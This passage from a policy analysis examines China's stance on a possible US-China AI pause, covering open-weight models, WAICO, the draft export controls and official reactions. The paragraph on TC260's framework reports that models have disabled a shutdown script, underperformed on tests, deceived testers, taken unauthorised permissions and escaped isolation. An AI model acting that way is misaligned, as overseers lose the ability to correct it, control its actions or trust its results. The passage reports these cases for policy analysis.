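
Scientists also use Chinese open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers use in their papers. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44 per cent used an open-weight one, and 60.5 per cent of those used a Chinese one. Chinese open-weight models were therefore the main tool in about 27 per cent of the single-family papers. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 62.1 per cent of papers that used several families, but this is weaker evidence of preference, because researchers often include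 a model only to compare it with others.

These figures are weak evidence of how many people use Chinese models. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a company may serve a million customers from a single download. *The ATOM Report* sorts models by the developer's country, not the user's, so its totals include use inside China. The OpenRouter share excludes closed models, where American companies do most of their business. Chinese models probably lead among open models, but their share of all AI use outside China is unknown.

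### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Xi's Shanghai speech

Beijing has built a diplomatic programme around this popularity. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the 29 founding members. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also includes Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and gives totals of 10 African and 12 Asian members. China had proposed the body a year earlier but had not won formal approval.

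UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, but no major Western democracy joined.

President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day. In his speech (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning system. Another official at the conference promised the world high-performance open-source models, according to the Shanghai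 government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

The training offer is small. If China spread 1,000 places a year evenly over roughly 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight. Free models can reach far more people, and each extra user costs China almost nothing. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, sees their popularity as a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. She thinks WAICO has more appeal than China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced.

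Published weights alone create only weak dependence. Beijing can't switch off a model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded, and the ministry can switch to an American model if a better one appears. China would gain more leverage by also supplying the chips, cloud services and technical standards, but Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad. For now, free models bring China goodwill and familiarity with its technology more than direct leverage.

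Washington is competing for the same countries. Hajdari reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled American diplomats on 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing. He told them to promote American AI products as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

Beijing has since proposed controls that could limit what its labs give away. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would prohibit or restrict, including 23 in AI. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It also required exporters to register certain transfers from the day of publication, including sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and changes that put a technology's owner under foreign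 control.

The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on the state's "core data" and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would restrict exports of other large-model technology that meets any one of three thresholds. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, lists these as more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and a place in the global top ten.

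Most open-weight releases would avoid these restrictions. Technology that a lab has already released as open source or described in a public paper is exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, a process that Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) describes as close to allowing export on filing. The same report says WAICO members would get extra help with technology for training and joint projects, so the controls would also give countries a reason to join. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

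Three Chinese models show how this would work. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (南风窗, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The exemption covers K3 and the published version of Qwen, whose weights are public, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Baidu would therefore need permission to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's servers, although it could release the weights worldwide under an automatic licence.

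That makes more sense if Beijing mainly fears losing control of its companies than if it aims to stop technology spreading. 南风窗 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

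The draft also gives Beijing more control over future releases. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licences by 22 October, so the system was already working. Licences are automatic, but the ministry could change that. Officials have considered tighter limits. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes earlier talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

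### If an agreement stops publication

A training halt would not by itself prevent labs from publishing models below the ceiling. Governments might also ban publication because they could not monitor everyone who downloaded a model. How much such a ban would hurt China depends on whether frontier models keep improving.

The table assumes that Chinese labs publish their best models, are seven months behind today and would stay that far behind without an agreement. Pacing halves the speed of AI progress in both countries. A publication ban stops labs from publishing anything better than today's best open model.

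| Terms in force for two years | How far the best free Chinese model trails the best American product at the end |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 7 months |
| Pacing, publication allowed | 7 months |
| Pacing, publication banned | 19 months |
| Training halt, publication banned | 7 months |
| Training halt with a ceiling at the American level, publication allowed | 0 months |

The ban does the most damage when combined with pacing, because China's free models would stop improving while American products continued to improve. A 19-month lag would be hard to offset with a low price, since the price of a given level of capability also falls quickly. During a halt, the ban would prevent China from publishing better models, but K3 and its contemporaries would remain about as competitive as they are now.

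A ban would leave China some influence, because Chinese companies could still sell access to newer models from their own servers, and the training programmes and regional centers could continue. But selling access would expose the companies to the chip shortage and to customers' distrust of Chinese hosting, two problems that publishing the models avoids. A ban that applied equally to China and the United States would therefore hurt China more, because American companies already sell most of their best models as closed services.

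### If the frontier stops and publication continues

If the pause set the ceiling at the level of the best released American model, Chinese labs would probably catch up within a year and a half, and closed American products would then lose most of their advantage in quality. Suppose a task costs $5 on an American model and $1 on a Chinese model that a local company downloads for free and hosts. A customer will pay the extra $4 only if the American answer is worth at least that much more. If the answers are equally good, the American company has to cut its price or offer something else.

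American companies could still compete with free Chinese models. Customers pay for reliability, support and software that fits their existing systems, and American companies have many more chips to provide a fast service. A free model can also be expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so a user would need about 15 H200 chips just to hold it in memory. Many customers in poorer countries would have to rent access from a cloud company, which might well be American.

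American labs could respond by publishing weights too. They keep their best models closed largely because those models are better than the free ones, and a long halt would weaken that reason. Schaefer's argument about dependence relies on a shortage of cheap, open American models, so China would lose part of its gain if that shortage ended.

China would probably still gain overall under these terms, because its models would be closer to the best available than they are today. For the same reason, American companies would have a strong commercial motive to ask for a ban on publication.

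### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety case for such a ban is that publishing a model's weights is permanent. Other people keep and re-upload copies, so deleting the original does little. If governments discovered during a pause that existing models were more dangerous than they had thought, they could order companies to shut off access to closed models, but the open ones would stay in circulation.

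Outsiders, including those in countries that had not signed the agreement, could also train a published model further. Raising it far above the ceiling would still take a large training run, and inspectors could look for the chips. Removing its safeguards takes much less compute, so inspectors would probably miss it.

*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that American officials already see Chinese open models as a particular danger because the models give criminals and other hostile users easy access to powerful tools. It adds that the documents released with DeepSeek V4 omitted safeguards common at American labs.

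Yuyuan Tantian, by contrast, argues that publishing a model lets many more institutes and governments check it for danger, because testing takes far fewer chips than training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argues that outside researchers can find weaknesses and build defences, though his company sells the chips on which people run open models. Both are probably right that more people would find more faults. But after publication, nobody can make every user install a corrected version, so this is a better argument for testing models before release.

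China already has some of the procedures this would require. Its models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, although Hajdari notes that the rules don't cover changes made afterwards. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities and stricter limits on what companies may release. The thresholds in the October draft could also help officials decide which models to test first. An agreement could allow publication after such tests, or set a lower ceiling for open models than for closed ones. The lower ceiling would be easier to enforce, but China would bear most of the burden.

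### Whether labs will keep publishing anyway

Open models are worth more to the Chinese state than to the labs that make them. When a foreign cloud company hosts an open model, the developer may earn nothing. Schaefer points out that labs are more tempted to keep models closed for revenue as frontier training gets more expensive, and that publishing models gets riskier as they grow more powerful. Baidu has already kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

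A halt would reduce labs' need for revenue, since they would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs, but it would also give them more to lose by publishing their models. Today a lab that publishes its best model can hope to replace it with a better one within months. During a long halt, it would be giving competitors a product they could sell for years. Beijing might then have to subsidise publication to keep its supply of free models for foreign partners. If labs were going to close their best models in any case, China would lose much less by agreeing to a publication ban.

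## Party rule and the risks of fast AI progress

The Chinese Communist Party could gain from slower AI progress because it would have longer to bring each new use of AI under its control. In the autumn of 2026, its officials and journals warned of many dangers from AI, including threats to the regime and to human survival. But they mostly propose regulating AI at home to deal with these dangers while development continues. The Party's desire for domestic control therefore gives it some reason to want limits on American models, but much less reason to accept a halt to China's own training.

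The main argument for slowing AI is that it would give regulators time to catch up. New models arrive every few months, while a law can take years. If capabilities stopped advancing for two years, Chinese regulators could test the models already in use, write rules for them and train officials to enforce them before the next generation arrived. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that technology is already outpacing the law, which makes regulation harder.

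### The security minister's six risks

That minister is Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026, he published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. The table uses the Chinese summary of his six risks and adds the likely effect of a training halt on each.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Likely effect of a training halt |
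|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces mass-producing rumours and deepfakes | Little, because existing models can already do this |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which find software flaws quickly | Slower improvement in attack tools, if American labs complied |
| Leaks of secrets | Foreign spies mining data, and Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign AI products | Little |
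| Foreign dominance of technology | Blacklists, export controls and closed models | None directly, though it could prolong the American lead |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | More time for the law to catch up |
| Warfare | AI in intelligence, targeting and command | Little, unless the halt covered military models |

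Chen puts political risks first, perhaps partly because his job as state security minister is to look for hostile forces. He notes that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026, and warns that hostile forces can use AI to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism cheaply and in bulk. He calls this a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the Party worries most about its control of the political process.

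The six do not include job losses or AI escaping human control. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that Chen does not mention human extinction, and thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A training halt would do little to prevent that, because deepfakes are already convincing and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

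The pause would help most with cyberattacks, because the danger grows with each generation of models and much of it comes from American models. Thorbecke describes a case that combines Chen's first two risks. In September, a small California security company showed how it could simulate a major breach of WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends on. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has since dealt with the weakness.

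### Losing control of AI

Other official texts do take loss of control seriously. On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay appeared, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a new version of its guidance on AI risks. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, directed the work, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of accelerating through recursive self-improvement. The committee urges vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. This concern is similar to the first reason Amodei had given two days earlier for pacing.

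The committee also describes models that take permissions they were never given, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. In another of its cases, a model broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to improve its test score. This case closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face.

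Yet TC260's statement of principles makes innovation the "first priority" and calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. The framework therefore shows that Chinese regulators know the technical case for slowing down, though they have not drawn Amodei's conclusion from it.

The strongest warning came from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In its issue of 16 November, an essay signed Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the passage on 27 November in an extract on its website, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*

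Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post gives reasons for caution. Readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The essay also doesn't call for slower development.

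The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan recommends that governments set safety red lines but leave industry room to experiment. The essay is good evidence that Party writers are now allowed to discuss human extinction in print, but only weak evidence that the leadership expects it.

A year earlier, Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, had warned of a possible "Chernobyl accident" in AI. He proposed safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and backup systems that tolerate failures. The comparison is pointed because the party has studied the Soviet collapse closely, but a doctoral researcher does not speak for the leadership.

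Sheehan told Derek Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that AI is now by far the technology Beijing cares about most, but that China's leaders, unlike Americans, do not see every new development as a step toward AGI. If he is right, each new safety incident will do less to persuade Beijing to accept a halt than to persuade people in Washington who already expect AGI.

### Information and private power

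AI could weaken the Party's control of information even without hostile foreigners. Censors can delete a published post, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. A more capable model can also discuss a forbidden subject in more ways than a list of banned words can catch. A pause would give censors a fixed set of models to study, though Chinese labs could still train new ones up to the permitted limit.

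The companies that build the models might also become too powerful. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described this possibility in a blog post that spread widely in China in September (translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang 2026). Liu imagined two futures. In one, which he called communism, everybody's living standards rise, but he broke off his account of it in case the censors objected. In the other, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI.

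Liu's remedy is for companies to supply frontier AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, rather than to pause. He is particularly worried about Anthropic controlling the best models. Chen's fear of monopoly is also about foreign countries, and none of his six risks concerns the power of Chinese technology companies.

The main evidence that Beijing fears its own companies is how it has treated them. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2026, Beijing ordered Meta and the agent developer Manus to undo their deal. In both cases the government was willing to impose large commercial losses, but it acted against particular companies and did not restrict the technology. Because it can discipline companies directly, it has little need to halt AI training to control them.

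### Jobs

Youth unemployment was high in China before AI agents came into wide use. The official rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and the National Bureau of Statistics then stopped publishing the figure for several months. When it resumed, it used a new measure that excludes students. That rate was 18.9 per cent in August 2025. Slow growth and a mismatch between degrees and jobs could explain these rates without AI, but any further loss of entry-level work would hit a group the government is already nervous about.

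Officials have acknowledged the risk to jobs. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, the planning agency, told a press conference on 3 November 2026 that the government would monitor AI's effect on employment and provide broad social protection for workers who lose out, ifeng reports. The second version of TC260's framework, from 2025, had already added employment to the risks it covers, according to a legal scholar interviewed on state television.

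Some people building Chinese AI expect it to affect their own jobs. Liu specialises in kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. He thinks AI will write them as well as he does within six months or a year, and expects to keep his job by supervising AI agents.

A training halt would protect only some jobs. Companies could still replace workers whose tasks existing models can do, and the AI Plus programme encourages them to adopt those models quickly. But a halt would delay the continual learning that DeepSeek's founder thinks AI needs before it can really replace employees. The economic case against a halt treats that delay as lost output, though part of it would benefit a government worried about unemployment.

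The motive is real but probably weak. If Beijing were seriously alarmed about jobs, it could start by slowing adoption, which needs no agreement with Washington. Instead, it has set targets for faster adoption, and at the same press conference the NDRC promised to extend AI Plus with detailed plans for key industries.

### What Beijing's existing controls show

China already has ways to delay a model's release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to register their algorithms and carry out security assessments. The rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90 per cent of a model's answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought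 to answer.

These controls apply when a company offers a service to the public. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that stays inside the company, so a lab can train a very capable model without registering it. Regulators can keep a dangerous or disloyal chatbot off the market, but they would need new powers to enforce a ceiling on training. Officials have begun to sort models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in the draft export controls of October 2026, but so far only to decide which models may leave the country.

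The NDRC wants to regulate more of AI's life cycle. Wang promised faster legislation and safety standards for every stage, and said developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods to reduce the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes, which let them try new products under looser rules. In July, the agency had made a similar promise to speed up the AI Law. In November, Caixin noted that China still had no single national law on AI.

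TC260's framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use it to judge companies. The framework combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. With those gaps, the government would struggle to certify that a model was below an agreed capability ceiling.

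Some Chinese writers want tighter controls. In a *People's Daily* essay of 1 December, Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, called for entry requirements for high-risk AI, continuous monitoring and a list of forbidden uses. These measures could slow individual products considerably. But official writers usually present safety as a way to keep development going. Xinhua, explaining Xi's July speech, wrote that keeping AI controllable was not meant to shackle it, and a January report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology described safety as a core element to build into the "flywheel" of development.

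Beijing can slow its companies down and has often done so for political reasons. There is much less evidence that it wants to slow AI as a whole.

### Why the Party might prefer faster AI

AI also makes it easier to govern and to watch people. Cowhig (2026) notes, when introducing his translation of Chen's essay, that the AI Plus programme covers city management, public safety, law enforcement and control of the internet. Software that can read millions of messages or combine records from many agencies lets a government notice discontent earlier and with fewer officials. Dissidents can also use AI, for example to write leaflets, but the police have far more computers and can use it to find out who wrote them.

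Much of this advantage would survive a training halt, because the police could keep using existing models and apply them to more data. The Party would give up the next improvement, such as agents that could carry out a long investigation by themselves. The surveillance argument therefore counts heavily against restrictions on using AI and only moderately against a halt to training.

A stronger objection is that a pause could slow economic growth. The Party has long justified its rule partly by rising living standards, and Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places the Party's approach to AI in a longer history of treating science as a main means of development and state-building. A government that presents technological progress as proof of its competence would find a long halt awkward to explain, particularly if the Americans had proposed it. A short halt would do it less harm, since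 most companies have yet to adopt the models that already exist.

In Chen's view, falling behind the United States would also threaten the regime. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants the state to mobilise the whole country's resources behind it. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, grouped with faulty chips and insecure software. Chen and Framework 3.0 both treat dependence on American technology as a security problem. An agreement that froze the American lead would make the Party safer from runaway AI but, by their reasoning, less safe from the United States.

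Fear of falling behind could also lead a government to favor a pause, if it thought American labs were about to pull far ahead. That reason is about relative power, though, and would apply to any country in China's position, whoever ruled it.

### Whether control at home is a reason to accept limits from abroad

Beijing can slow Chinese AI companies without a treaty, and it could restrict their models immediately if it feared only what those models might do to Chinese society. An international agreement would help in two situations: when the danger comes from foreign models, or when Beijing wants to slow down but is afraid to do so alone.

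Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models create a 4 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that reaches China and Chinese models a 1 per cent chance. If China alone halved its risk, the total would fall from 5 to about 4.5 per cent. If both countries halved theirs, it would fall to about 2.5 per cent, and four-fifths of the reduction would come from the American side. A Party that took loss of control seriously would therefore have good reason to want an agreement that bound both countries. Qing Yuan argues similarly in *Qiushi* that these risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

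Competition could also keep Beijing from acting on its own fears. Liu gives the same reason for continuing to work on AI that he expects to end his career, saying that other companies would build it if he stopped. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries do face a dilemma of this kind, although he doubts that superintelligence would give either of them a decisive advantage. In an interview with the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance, says the race must slow down and that this requires an agreement between China and the United States. China Youth Daily's website republished the interview, so the idea is evidently not taboo, but a foreigner's opinion does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

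The Party's desire for control also makes it wary of the inspections that an agreement would need. Inspectors would have to examine Chinese data centers, and perhaps models and training records. Chen's third risk is that foreign intelligence agencies will obtain this kind of information. *Qiushi* defends each country's right to choose its own way of governing AI, and recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Those projects might build trust, but they would be far less intrusive than letting foreigners count chips.

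For these reasons, the Party's desire for control fits pacing better than a training halt. Chinese companies are used to waiting for approval before a release, and pacing would extend this familiar procedure by adding a testing period before they could use a new model for further research. Chinese regulators could run the tests themselves and decide how much to tell foreigners, so the US government would have to decide whether to trust the results.

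## Development rights, security and sanctions in Chinese statements

The Chinese government's main statements on AI neither reject nor propose a pause that would bind China and the United States equally. Since 2023 they have been based on three claims: every country has an equal right to develop AI, development and security go together, and unilateral sanctions violate both principles. In autumn 2026, when American lab leaders called for a slowdown, Chinese diplomats answered with versions of these claims. The blunter refusals came from commentators in state media and scientists who advise the government.

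### How the three claims came together

President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The Initiative already covered development rights, security and sanctions. The official text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". A copy on a Ministry of Commerce website includes the demand for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a passage against forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. The Initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions.

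The US Commerce Department had extended its chip controls the day before the Initiative's release. Chinese officials must have drafted most of the Initiative before the extension, but the original controls had by then been in force for a year.

Together, these claims form an argument against export controls. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, no country may withhold the means to do so from another. If development matters as much as security, Washington cannot justify export controls on security grounds alone. And if AI safety requires countries to cooperate, sanctions that divide them make everyone less safe.

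The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building on 1 July 2024, by consensus and with American support. Capacity building here means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing they need to use AI. The resolution turned the claim of an equal right to develop AI into a practical request for help. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China could cite that phrase against export controls, but it was mild enough for the United States to accept.

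A year later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) described AI as an "international public good". This changed the argument slightly, because a country that restricted chips now stood accused of keeping a shared benefit from others as well as infringing their rights.

The planning agency and other departments issued a further plan on 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) says the plan covers eight areas, including access to computing power and open-source development. Ten days earlier, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, presented the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 plan as parts of one policy to let developing countries "benefit equally" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry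 of Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

In 2026, China complained about sanctions most sharply when replying to Washington. On 24 April, after the United States accused China of taking AI labs' intellectual property, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told it to end its "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In June his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). The commerce ministry was harsher in September, calling American complaints about distillation groundless and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press, 2026).

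A pause could satisfy some of these principles and violate others, depending on its terms. A common ceiling on training would count as equal rules, but it would fail the stricter test of equal opportunities if export controls stayed in place. A halt that held each company at its present level would also fail that test.

### What the foreign ministry said in September

Guo gave the first official reply to Amodei's pacing essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he says that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest. Where the English has "fear-mongering", Xinhua's Chinese version has 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives".

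The English word sounds like a dismissal of the danger from AI. The Chinese phrase is broader and could also cover stories about the danger from China, which Chinese diplomats have long complained about. But Xinhua's Chinese headline narrows it to narratives about an AI threat, so the original is not clearly milder than the English.

Reports also differ on what Guo was answering. Xinhua's Chinese report refers to calls by Sam Altman and Elon Musk to slow AI down. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the question concerned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. If Global Times is right, Guo may have been objecting mainly to the treatment of China as an enemy. He does not mention a slowdown in either Xinhua version.

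News reports have attributed more to the ministry than it said. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) writes that both presidents had rejected the idea, but for China she cites only Guo's remark. In *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Faisal (2026) says the ministry dismissed the proposals as designed to preserve American supremacy, but commentators in Global Times made that argument, not the ministry.

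The next day a reporter asked Guo about the calls for a slowdown and how China assesses AI's risks. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), was much more conciliatory. He said AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to strengthen safeguards against losing control of it, and that China gave equal emphasis to development and security. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

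Guo had an easy opportunity to rule out a Chinese slowdown and didn't, but he didn't express interest in one either. His preference for the UN would be a convenient reason to decline a plan written in San Francisco or Washington. It could also mean a long delay, because a framework based on broad consensus would need far more signatures than a deal between the two countries that build nearly all frontier models.

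Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, came closest to endorsing a limit. He told Newsweek at the end of September that the two countries needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of engaging in an arms race, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). "Brakes" could mean a slowdown or a pause, but the statement does not commit either country to using them, and Xie did not say what would trigger them or how inspectors would check them.

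Xie also complained about sanctions. He warned against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI and called decoupling and self-isolation "the real recipe for risk". He cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which, he said, an open-weight Chinese model "came to the rescue". In his account, Washington would make AI safer by lifting its restrictions on technology.

### The argument in Global Times

*Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party's *People's Daily*, attacked the slowdown proposals for a week. Castillo and Chan report that its 13 September editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Most of the experts the newspaper interviewed objected to the proposals' motives or terms, and few argued that slowing down would be wrong in itself.

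Their strongest point is that Amodei's plan asks for China's cooperation while restricting its chips and models, which Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), finds contradictory. This is a fair description of the plan. Amodei wanted measures that would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, and he also wanted China to join in pacing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, raised a similar question with the Associated Press, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while denying China frontier compute.

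The argument about commercial motives is weaker. The leading companies may well have such motives, but a self-interested proposal can still reduce a real danger. The newspaper noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a share sale, which could raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers.

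Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow while it continued (Qi). Later events partly contradict this prediction. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model, and Altman says OpenAI slowed its internal development and that this hurt its ability to compete. The delays are short, though, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed how much the companies lost.

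The table sorts the main objections by whether they would still apply if a pause bound both countries equally.

| Objection | Who made it | Would equal terms answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington asks for cooperation while restricting chips | Xiang Ligang | Only if they included relief from export controls |
| Governance must not lock in existing advantages | Xin Qiang, Fudan University | Yes, if Chinese labs could train up to the American level |
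| Companies want others to slow down while they continue | Ma Jihua | Yes, if inspections worked |
| Audits and safety rules cost later entrants more | Liu Dian, Fudan University | Partly, because smaller companies would still find them harder to afford |
| Development comes first | Gao Wen, Peng Cheng Laboratory | No |

In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin's objection is the freeze argument in diplomatic language. Xin also warned that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards, so he was asking for an agreement on better terms. Gao made the last objection in Hong Kong in December, and it did not appear in Global Times.

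### Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan in Hong Kong

Three prominent advisers discussed the slowdown calls on 2 December, at a forum that Hong Kong University of Science and Technology ran with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported the debate the next day. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest account of that report. Faisal's article draws on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

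Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over one concern or another. This goes further than the foreign ministry's formula, which gives development and security equal weight.

But Gao made an exception for systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own goals, which he would restrict. This overlaps with the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit, since a model that builds its successor could alter the successor's goals. Gao therefore seems to oppose a general halt but leaves room for a narrow one. The headline about Chinese leaders rejecting a slowdown omits this exception and wrongly presents Gao, an adviser, as a leader.

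Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and he called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Aviation regulators ground aircraft after serious faults, so his comparison allows for temporary stops based on evidence, though he did not draw that conclusion.

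Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who chaired the discussion, sounded more worried. He warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This warning supports acting before the evidence Gong wants is available.

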